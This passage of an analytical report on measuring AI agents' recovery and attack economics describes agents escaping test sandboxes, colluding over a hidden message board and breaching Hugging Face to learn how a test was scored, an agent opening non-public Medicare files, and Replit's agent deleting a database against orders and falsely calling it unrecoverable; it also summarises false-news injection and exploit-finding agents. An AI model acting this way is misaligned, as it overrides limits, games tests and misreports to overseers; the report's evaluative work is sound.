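The 20-minute objective for the medication agent is more than a thousand times longer than the one-second limit in the June 2025 proposal. In this hospital, the agent affects the patient only through a nurse, and a pharmacist can take over for a while. An agent that controlled an infusion pump might well need a limit of a second or less. The limit therefore depends on what the agent does and who can replace it, not on whether its work is medical.

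### The probability of missing the limit

With a limit in place, an evaluator can measure how often recovery takes too long. If $T$ is the recovery time after a fault and $L$ is the limit, the overrun probability is

$$P(T > L).$$

Of the ten runs timed earlier, four recovered within five minutes, so the estimated overrun probability for a five-minute limit is 6/10. One recovered within one minute, so the estimate for a one-minute limit is 9/10. Runs that never recovered count as overruns. Both estimates are rough because they come from only ten runs.

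For the medication agent's 20-minute objective, the estimate is 5/10. For the invoice agent's 60-hour objective, the same data only narrow the estimate to between 0/10 and 5/10, because the evaluator stopped watching after 30 minutes. An evaluator has to watch each run until it recovers or the limit passes.

The probability that an agent misses its recovery limit after a fault doesn't measure how often faults happen. An agent that has 20 faults a year and misses its limit after 10% of them will miss it about twice a year. The UK tolerances deliberately leave out frequency and apply to each disruption separately, so an agent that is down for 25 minutes every day would meet a 30-minute limit each time but be unavailable for more than 12 hours a month. The probability also doesn't reflect how late the recovery was, so the evaluator should report the longest overrun too.

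For a critical task, overruns should be rare, and rare events need many tests. Suppose the true overrun probability is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no overruns in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

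$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no run exceeds the downtime limit, the 95% upper bound on the overrun rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. After 10 runs without an overrun, this approximation gives 30%, while the exact bound is about 26%. After 100 such runs, the bound is about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs with no overruns, or about 4,700 with exactly one.

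With a 20-minute limit, 3,000 runs take at most 1,000 hours of testing, which an evaluator could spread over many copies of a simulated hospital. A 60-hour limit raises the maximum to 180,000 hours, or about 20 years, though the total would be much lower if most runs recovered quickly. The annual exercises in the continuity rules can't provide this kind of evidence, since 3,000 of them would take 3,000 years, but they can still show that a backup doesn't work or that nobody knows whom to call.

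The bound also applies only to the kinds of faults tested. Running the same lost-connection test 3,000 times provides no evidence about a poisoned tool or a fault the evaluator didn't think of. The runs may not be independent either. If they all use the same model and payment service, one hidden flaw could affect every run that meets a particular condition, and the test might never include that condition.

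A company can rely less on such estimates by adding a separate timer that stops the agent or hands the task to a person when the limit approaches. It would still have to test the timer and the person's ability to take over, but a simple timer is easier to test than a language model's ability to recover from every kind of fault.

### Agents that keep running while wrong

None of these rules sets a separate limit for AI agents, and it isn't clear that any regulator or standards body has published one. The rules cover an agent only as part of a larger service or system. If a bank's agent processes payments, for example, the bank would have to list the agent among the technology behind its payment service.

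The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a service as outside its tolerance if the service is still running but its integrity is insufficient, a problem that is especially common with agents. The false exchange rate would therefore count as a disruption from 09:00, even though the expense agent kept paying claims until 09:45. The EU's technical standard similarly requires firms to plan for the quality of a critical function falling to an unacceptable level, as well as for its complete failure.

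But a single limit for both situations would be a mistake. The hospital can manage without its invoice agent for 72 hours, but it wouldn't want the agent to send money to the wrong people for 72 hours. Time spent acting wrongly needs its own limit, which depends on how quickly the damage builds up:

$$\text{longest time acting wrongly} = \frac{\text{largest acceptable loss}}{\text{loss per hour}}.$$

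Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 payments an hour and a fault adds an average of $50 to each. The hospital then loses $2,000 an hour. If it can accept a loss of $500, it has to detect the fault and stop the agent within 15 minutes. For an agent that makes 400 payments an hour, the limit falls to 90 seconds. Speeding up an agent without improving its monitoring therefore makes the same fault more expensive.

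The company can also gain time by delaying the agent's actions. If the expense agent had queued its payments for noon instead of sending them at once, nobody would have received the wrong amount before the company found the fault at 09:40. Staff would have had more than two hours to remove or correct the affected payments. In ISO 26262's terms, the queue lengthens the fault-tolerant time interval. It doesn't speed up detection, and it helps only with tasks that can wait.

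For the medication agent, the first wrong dose may cause serious harm, so loss per hour is the wrong measure. If a nurse usually gives the dose five minutes after receiving the advice, the hospital has five minutes to catch a mistake. An independent check of the dose against the patient's weight could do this in seconds. The check must use a weight that the agent can't change, and it would miss errors caused by a wrong weight in the patient's record.

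How to respond when a check finds a fault also depends on the task. Stopping is usually the safe choice for the invoice agent, because suppliers can wait a few days. The Prudential Regulation Authority recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure its data is correct. It doesn't expect firms to resume a service on time if that would be inappropriate. A recovery score for agents should make the same allowance, since a strict deadline could reward a company for restarting an agent before anyone has checked its data.

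For other tasks, stopping can itself cause harm. An agent that adjusts an infusion pump can't safely switch off if the patient needs a steady supply of the drug. Its safe state might be to hold the last rate that a doctor approved and call a nurse. Even the medication adviser can safely stop only while someone else is available to work out the doses.

ISO 22301 includes a minimum business continuity objective, the lowest level of service that an organisation can accept during a disruption. At that level, the medication agent could stop giving new advice but continue to display doses that a pharmacist had already confirmed. The invoice agent could prepare payments for a person to approve. An evaluator would measure the time from the fault to this reduced service and the time to full service separately, each against its own limit.

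## What an attack on or by an agent costs and earns

How long a faulty agent keeps running also affects whether it is worth attacking, because a thief may be able to keep collecting money until someone stops the agent. Whether the attack is profitable depends on how much the thief spent, including on failed attempts.

### The break-even value

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A success brings a net take of $g$, which is what the attacker keeps after expenses such as laundering the money. The average attempt earns $pg$, so the attack makes money if

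$$pg > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad g > \frac{c}{p}.$$

The ratio $c/p$ is the break-even value, the smallest take per success that covers the cost.

If an attempt costs $2 and 2% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 50 attempts per success on average and has to take at least $100 per success to break even. In the expense example, the break-even value was $400, but the attacker took only $300 per success.

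Many attacks also need work in advance, such as building a tool or setting up false accounts. A fixed cost of $5,000 spread over 1,000 targets adds $5 to each attempt:

$$\frac{\$2 + \$5{,}000/1{,}000}{0.02} = \$350.$$

The break-even value would be $25,100 with only ten targets and $102.50 with 100,000. An attack that would lose money against one company can therefore be profitable if thousands of companies use the same vulnerable tool.

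The spread of a fault and the time it lasts both raise the take. If the attacker collects $r$ per hour from each of $n$ agents for $t$ hours, then $g = nrt$, and the attack breaks even after

$$t = \frac{c}{p\,n\,r}.$$

With a break-even value of $100 and a take of $200 an hour, one compromised agent has to run for 30 minutes before the attacker profits. If three agents share the compromised tool, ten minutes is enough. A company that always stops its agents before the break-even point makes the attack unprofitable, even if it can't prevent it. Stopping agents quickly only works against losses that build up over time, because a thief who empties an account in one transfer has finished before anyone can react.

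*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm although many known attacks would work on them. An attacker who targets thousands of people at once has to take enough from the average victim to cover the cost of all the attempts. In the example above, 1,000 attempts cost $7,000 in total and 20 succeed. If 19 of those accounts are empty and one holds $2,000, the attacker loses $5,000, even though the vulnerability is real and one victim has lost $2,000.

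The argument is weaker if the attacker can tell in advance which account holds the $2,000. A language model that sorts through possible targets cheaply could make that account easier to find, so attacks that used to lose money on average may become profitable.

### Trading agents and false news

An attack can greatly affect its victims and still earn the attacker nothing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies agents that read the news and place stock orders. The attacker in the study can post text in public but has no access to the agent, no capital and no brokerage account.

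The tests covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares it ordered. False news succeeded in 62% of cases on average, compared with 14% for text meant to override the agent's instructions. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of a smaller set of tests that used five of the strongest attacks.

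To measure the economic effect, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each false item that pushed the agent to buy led to orders worth about $16,000. Writing and posting an item cost less than a cent, so at a 62% success rate an attacker needs to earn less than two cents per successful item to break even.

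However, the attacker in this study makes no money, because the $16,000 buys shares that stay in the victim's account. Someone with capital and fast market access could profit by buying shares before the agents do and selling them after the agents' orders raise the price. Wang and Saxena estimate this profit at about $10 per agent, but they did not test it.

The estimate rests on how much an order moves the price. For a thinly traded stock they assume a price impact of about $10^{-7}$, in a unit that is hard to interpret. Their range of $5 to $20 per order makes sense if the price rises by one ten-millionth for every dollar of orders. An order of size $Q$ then costs the buyer about

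$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-7} \times Q^2,$$

because the buyer pays half of the total price rise on average. For a $16,000 order, that comes to about $13. The six companies in the replay are large or mid-sized, so the real cost would probably be lower.

The attacker would have to compete with other traders for that money. Suppose accounts and market access cost $5,000, 62% of agents respond, and each agent that responds yields $10. The attacker would need to target about 800 agents to break even. Wang and Saxena do not say how many agents would make the attack worthwhile.

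The number could be much smaller if all the agents trade at the same moment. Under the formula above, ten simultaneous orders cost the buyers about $1,280 in total, or $128 each instead of $13, because the cost grows with the square of the total order. Wang and Saxena mention this effect but don't include it in their $10. The formula probably exaggerates the impact of very large orders, so neither figure is reliable for thousands of agents.

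The victims' results have little to do with the attacker's profit. The table shows how a two-month campaign of false news changed the final value of an account that started with $10,000.

| Stock | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
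| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

Most victims of false good news ended up richer, because it made them buy stocks that then happened to rise. They also took on more risk without choosing to, and the largest fall from the account's peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average. In a falling market, the same campaign could have cost them thousands of dollars, and the attacker would still have earned nothing.

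The cost-to-impact ratio in the June 2025 proposal could therefore take almost any value, depending on how impact is defined. If impact means the orders that the attack forces, one cent moves $16,000 of orders and the exploit looks extremely dangerous. If it means the average victim's loss from false good news, the ratio is negative.

The study also shows why lowering the success rate may not deter an attacker whose attempts are almost free. In one set of tests, attacks changed a single agent's action in 75% of runs, but in only 9% when three analyst agents reported to an aggregator before the trader acted. To break even, the attacker would still need to earn only about 11 cents per successful attack, up from about 1 cent.

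Limiting how much an attacker can gain would do more. Wang and Saxena suggest capping how far one unverified news item can change an agent's position, although they haven't tested this. A cap of 10% of the agent's $20,000 buying power would limit the forced order to $2,000. Under the price formula above, the buyer's cost would then fall from $13 to 20 cents, leaving very little for anyone to gain.

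### Agents that look for flaws in smart contracts

An agent can be the attacker's tool as well as the target, as it was in the trading study. The attacker's earnings are easiest to measure when the agent searches for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and move it automatically. Their code is often public. Researchers can copy the state of a blockchain into a simulator, let an agent attack the copy and count how much it would have stolen, without touching real funds.

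Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built such an agent, called A1. They tested it on 36 contracts that attackers had already exploited, running it twice with each of six models on every contract. Each run could test up to five versions of an exploit. A1 found working exploits for 26 of the contracts, with simulated revenue of $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from one contract, Uranium.

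The 432 runs cost about $335 in total. The average run cost about three cents with the cheapest models and $3.59 with OpenAI's o3-pro, which had the highest success rate, 54%.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a larger test of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced exploits for 207 of them, with simulated revenue of $550.1 million. The researchers separately examined 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, to reduce the chance that a model had read about the attack. Three models exploited 19 of these for up to $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

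Measuring only the success rate would have missed some large differences in how much money the agents took. In the simulation, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited one of the contracts, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in June 2026. The benchmark covers 541 past incidents and uses 200 of them to test exploitation. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation at an average model cost of $2.39 per contract. The researchers told the agents what kind of flaw each contract had and which function contained it, which gave them a considerable advantage.

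Another study, *EvoPoC* (2026), reports that every model it tested exploited more than 78% of contracts, with total simulated revenue from $86 million to $110 million. Some of its values look doubtful, such as up to $63.8 million for a contract called Uwerx, from which the real attacker took about $321,000 according to Gervais and Zhou. A1's simulated revenue for Uranium was $8.59 million, well below the $40.8 million the real attacker took. Simulated revenue can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate what an attacker actually takes.

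None of these totals is a profit, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable. A real attacker also has to pay to search all the contracts that turn out to be safe. Xiao and colleagues measured this cost in a second experiment by running GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. It found two exploitable contracts, worth $3,694 in simulation, and cost $3,476 to run.

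| | Gervais and Zhou, six models | Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 on new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts searched | 36 | 200 | 2,849 |
| Known to be vulnerable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model cost | $335 | About $478 | $3,476 |
| Simulated revenue | $9.33 million | $57.4 million | $3,694 |
| Revenue per dollar of model cost | About $27,800 | About $120,000 | $1.06 |

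### How firm the break-even estimates are

The experiment on new contracts fits the formula directly. Each run cost $1.22 and 2 of 2,849 succeeded, so

$$\frac{c}{p} = \frac{\$1.22}{2/2{,}849} \approx \$1{,}738.$$

The average exploit earned $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 each, or $218 in total.

Xiao and colleagues call this a proof of concept that profitable autonomous attacks are technically feasible. That is a fair description of the simulation, but two finds are too few to show that such a search is profitable on average. If the agent had found only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost about $1,000. With two finds, the expected number in a similar batch could plausibly be from 0.24 to 7.2, so the average flaw would have to be worth somewhere between about $480 and $14,000 for the search to break even.

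Someone else might also reach the money before the attacker does. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous researcher rescued the funds that the larger flaw put at risk. If someone else beat the attacker to the money half the time, the expected revenue would fall to $1,847, while the search would still cost $3,476. The calculation also omits the costs of building the agent, turning stolen tokens into usable money and avoiding arrest.

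Other assumptions make the attack look less profitable than it could be. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money. An attacker could also reduce the cost by filtering out unpromising contracts more carefully before running the agent.

Gervais and Zhou did include competition in their calculation. They assumed that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, that a scan costs $3, and that an attacker and a defender with the same technology each win the race half the time. The attacker's chance of a payout per scan is then 0.0005, and the break-even value is

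$$\frac{\$3}{0.001 \times 0.5} = \$6{,}000.$$

A defender who reports the flaw for a reward of 10% of the money at risk needs a contract worth $60,000 to break even, ten times what an attacker needs. Gervais and Zhou warn that this difference could let attackers dominate.

The $6,000 estimate is probably too low even on the paper's own data. The paper describes $3 as the cost that 95% of o3-pro's runs stay below, but the average run cost $3.59. The formula also assumes that every scan of a vulnerable contract finds the flaw, while o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of runs. Correcting both raises the attacker's break-even value to about $13,200. More competitors would also raise it. If ten equally capable groups searched the same contracts, each would win a tenth of the races, and the original $6,000 would become $30,000.

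### Attacks that only run up the victim's bill

Some attacks make an agent waste computing that its owner has to pay for. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested this through a malicious tool that the agent uses for an ordinary task. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large produced an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. (A token is a short piece of text, and model providers usually charge by the token.)

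The answers usually remained correct. With one Llama model, the attack inflated the output and the result was still correct in 96.2% of requests, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. Checking answers against a reference would therefore miss nearly all of these attacks.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (September 2026) reported an even larger ratio in *Persistent Billable State*. Across 243 runs with six model families, the total input over a session was up to 14,293 times the input of its first model call. That ratio is hard to interpret as harm because even a normal session with several calls has a ratio above one.

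The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, which is 136 times the 2.5 cents of the most expensive normal one. That ratio is far below 14,293. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 57,255 tokens in the earlier study would cost 57 cents. These amounts are trivial for one request, but a large service would owe $34,000 if 10,000 sessions each reached the $3.40 maximum.

A spending limit reduces the loss but can also stop legitimate work. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent completed 13 of 24 tasks under a fixed limit of 10 cents, and 22 under a policy that allowed more spending when the task was progressing. The researchers also searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software, and found visible signs of any such safeguard in only 71.

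The attacker receives none of the money that the victim spends, so the take is zero and the condition $pg > c$ fails for any positive cost. If a customer pays the attacker to do the damage, the take is instead the customer's fee, which has no fixed relation to the victim's bill.

For a saboteur or a competitor, who wants to cause harm and not to earn money, an evaluator can instead calculate how much damage a given budget buys. If $B$ is the budget and $D$ the damage from each success, the expected total is

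$$\frac{B}{c} \times p \times D.$$

An attacker with $1,000 can make 500 attempts costing $2 each. If 2% of them succeed and each success causes $5,000 of damage, the attacker can expect to cause $50,000 of damage. This expected damage belongs beside the break-even value in any safety report, since a company may not know who will attack it. It doesn't cover incidents in which no attacker pays anything.

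### How quickly the figures go out of date

A break-even value applies to particular models at particular prices. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 65.8% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, in just under six months. If an attacker's total cost fell at that rate, it would halve about every 3.9 months.

If the cost halves every $h$ months, an attack with break-even value $V$ and take $g$ becomes profitable after

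$$h \times \log_2\left(\frac{V}{g}\right) \text{ months}.$$

An attack that must earn $350 per success to break even but earns only $50 would then become profitable after about 11 months. A company that judged itself an unprofitable target might therefore have to reconsider within a year.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 65.8% figure covers only successful exploits, while most of the cost of a real search comes from contracts where the agent finds nothing. Other costs, such as the costs of market access or money laundering, may not fall at all.

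Newer models are also not always cheaper per attempt. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, an exploit attempt cost an average of $0.34 with GPT-5.2, $3.27 with GPT-5.4 and $2.39 with GPT-5.5. Simulated revenue rose from $9.2 million to $25.3 million and then $57.4 million. GPT-5.5 earned about six times as much as GPT-5.2 but cost seven times as much per attempt, so its revenue per dollar was slightly lower. For an attacker who can find enough vulnerable contracts, the older model would have been just as good an investment.

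The choice of model can matter as much as its age. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million at $4.45 per attempt. An evaluator who tests only the most capable model could overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 12. The researchers ran their main tests with safety filters switched off where possible, so an ordinary customer of the same companies might succeed less often.

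Given these differences, an evaluator should publish the cost per attempt, the success rate and the amount taken separately, along with the model and the date. Readers can then update whichever number has changed.

### Defenders can run the same search

The owner of a smart contract can use the same agents to find flaws before an attacker does. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench so that developers can use its agent to test contracts before releasing them.

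A contract's owner also has more reason to scan it than an outsider does. The $60,000 break-even value applies to an outsider who searches other people's contracts for a 10% reward, while an owner could lose the full amount and has only one contract to check. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that an attacker would be certain to find, a $3 scan that reliably detects it is worthwhile for any contract holding more than $3,000.

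Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much an organisation should spend on protection. Each further dollar usually prevents less damage than the last, so spending should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two common models of this decline, they proved that the best amount is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection, though other models allow a higher share.

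Suppose a contract holds $50,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is $50, so the Gordon–Loeb limit is about $18. That would pay for five scans at $3.59 but not for a human audit costing thousands of dollars. But the calculation includes only the owner's loss. If most of the money belongs to customers, an owner who doesn't have to compensate them will spend too little.

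Widespread scanning by defenders would also make attacks less profitable, because fewer contracts would still have easy flaws. In Gervais and Zhou's model, the attacker's break-even value rises from $6,000 to $60,000 when the share of vulnerable contracts falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% for exploiting contracts but only 23.4% for repairing them. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since an exploit could earn partial credit, while a repair had to block the attack without breaking any of the legitimate transactions in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but nearly all of them also stopped the contract from working normally. In 388 of the 541 past incidents, the contract had no mechanism for replacing its code, so the only good time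 to look for flaws was before release.

Defenders also have to start quickly. Gervais and Zhou used 19 past attacks to estimate how often A1 would find a flaw before the real attacker used it. For o3-pro, the chance falls from 46.5% with immediate detection to 21.0% after a week, a drop of a little more than half. Their abstract gives a larger fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range is the chance that a run finishes in time, whether or not it finds anything, while the second also requires the run to succeed.

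## Three incidents measured after the fact

An evaluator running an experiment picks the fault, times it and keeps the records, but investigators of a real incident have to reconstruct all of this from the surviving logs. Three incidents show how much they can recover. Agents from OpenAI breached the AI platform Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database.

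### How far the Hugging Face breach spread

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but some gained both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release.

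Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 went on to join the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of almost 60 each.

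The share that joined is easy to calculate:

$$\frac{700}{1{,}200} \approx 58\%.$$

The 58% figure covers only the agents that had already found the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. At the attack's height, on the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents using the board were taking part, a share much higher than 58%.

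The agents that went looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake. A safety team would therefore most want to know what share of the agents with impossible tasks joined, since that would show how risky such a task is. None of these percentages gives that share, and calculating it requires the number of impossible tasks.

The breach also isn't like a fault that passes from step to step. In the expense example, later calls went wrong because they used a false exchange rate. The agents on the message board received a plan, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Counting the agents that read about the attack would therefore overstate its spread. The number that joined doesn't show how many would have tried something similar alone, but a paired run without the message board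 could.

One agent organised much of the work, and the closest thing to a measure of its influence is how often its assignments reached other agents. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs (30%), the run's agent had at some point received an assignment from this organiser, directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 49%.

On the victim's side, the reports contain many counts and few totals:

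| What the agents reached | Count | Total needed for a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face production servers on which they ran code | 41 | All servers of that kind |
| Private code repositories they downloaded | 4 | All private repositories of the company |
| Customer datasets they opened | 5 | All datasets on the platform |

The first two counts come from OpenAI, and the third comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Even with all the totals, the corrupted ratio would be a poor guide. Five datasets would be close to zero as a share of all those Hugging Face hosts, and the ratio would leave out the passwords and keys the agents collected, which could have given access to many other systems.

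The severity of the losses also depends on whether they can be reversed. A company can make a stolen key useless by cancelling it, but it has no such remedy for copied source code. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI's timeline says the agents obtained production database credentials and dozens of keys for outside services, among other things. Both statements could be true, since Wolf may not count cancelled keys as critical, but a severity score would need a definition of "critical" that both companies accept.

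In one near miss, agents replaced a trusted file in one of OpenAI's internal stores with their own version, which other jobs could then have picked up. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Evaluators should record exposure separately from harm, because many jobs might have been exposed even though none is known to have been affected.

### How long the breach lasted

According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face server first returned internal information to an agent at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. All times in the table are measured from that moment.

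| Possible end of the clock | Date (UTC) | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | 16 July | About 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 8.5 days |
| OpenAI traces the breach to its own agents | 20 July | About 9 days |
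| OpenAI shuts down a remaining version from the same model family | 29 July | About 18 days |

The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The 2.4 days may partly reflect how long OpenAI's tests happened to run, not only how long Hugging Face took to stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. If the runs had been longer, the figure might have been higher with the same defence.

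The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, detection took between 1.8 and about 5 days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some of the delay.

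Hugging Face's analysis of the attack was delayed because it first tried commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure doesn't give the time lost before the switch. It also omits when the last rebuilt server returned to safe operation, so nobody can calculate Hugging Face's full recovery latency.

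For OpenAI, the starting point is harder to set. Its agents first used an internal service to reach the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert of 19 July, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Responders investigated, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. If the June alert counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, so the detection time is negative. Detection came only on 20 July if it requires someone to understand what the signal means.

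OpenAI's report contains one nearly complete recovery, but its recovery time is misleading. Late on 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July. Recovery took about five and a half hours from the opening of the incident, or a little over a day from the outage. But at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the outside internet again. Measuring recovery only until the service is back online would count this as a success, even though the service wasn't safe.

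The events of 19 July show the harm that can occur between detection and stopping. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. According to the timeline, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's internal stores 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, agents also solved one of the challenges they had been set, which would have counted as a pass if only the answer had been scored.

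For a few items, investigators know both when the damage began and when someone reversed it. An agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next day, so it existed for 8 hours and 7 minutes. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. If evaluators had the creation and removal times for each of these, they could draw the same kind of survival curve as for the test runs described earlier.

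### An attack without a paying attacker

The break-even formula compares what an attacker spends with what the attacker takes. In this case, the agents spent nothing of their own because OpenAI paid for their computing. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The formula gives opposite answers depending on whose costs it includes. For an agent that pays nothing, the break-even value is zero, so any improvement in its chance of passing makes the attack worthwhile. For OpenAI, which paid for the attack and earned nothing, no success rate could have made it profitable. Neither answer helps predict the next such incident. An evaluator would learn more from measuring how often agents receive impossible tasks and how often they then leave the permitted environment.

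The incident could still help to estimate what a criminal would pay for a similar attack. That would require the number of tokens the 700 agents used, the price of those tokens and the number of comparable attempts that failed. Wijk and colleagues' published estimate for investigating the incident is about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free of charge. They used it to study some 1,300 transcripts and run experiments, which works out to about $300 per transcript. The estimate covers only one of the investigations.

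The operator may also face legal costs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and it names two OpenAI entities. The possible total depends on what counts as one violation:

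| Unit | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Incident in which OpenAI lost control of agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Action that Hugging Face recovered | 17,600 | $88 million |

These sums are illustrations, since no court has ruled on the claims or chosen a unit. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains of. That could matter more than the penalties. Both would be costs to the company that ran the agents, so they don't belong in a formula for an attacker's profit, but they do affect how much that company should spend on preventing another incident.

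### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. California's complaint cites the incident, alleging that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that June.

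The 84 days can be divided only roughly because the date in August isn't exact. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A long delay in learning of the access points to weak monitoring, while a long delay in reporting it points to slow decisions by people who already knew.

These dates don't show the recovery time. Opening a file doesn't damage it, so the portal could have worked normally throughout, with zero downtime. The exposure lasted until someone had both closed the route to the files and deleted every copy the agent had made. An evaluator would need the times of both steps, and evidence that no copy remained in the agent's logs, in a training dataset or with an outside service.

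Measuring the spread would require the number of files, the number of people they concerned and a list of everything that later used their contents. A single file could hold a public form not yet released or the records of thousands of patients. The corrupted ratio is the wrong measure for either, because the agent may have corrupted nothing. The number of people affected and the sensitivity of the information are more useful for measuring disclosures of private data.

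There is also no attacker's gain to calculate, unless someone received the files and used or sold them. The number of days until notification still matters for the victims, because a government that doesn't know about the access can't warn the people affected or check whether the same route is still open.

### A deleted database that the agent called unrecoverable

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the database that the live application used. According to his posts on X, the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

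The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. When he asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it gave 95. Lemkin later tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. He also said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases.

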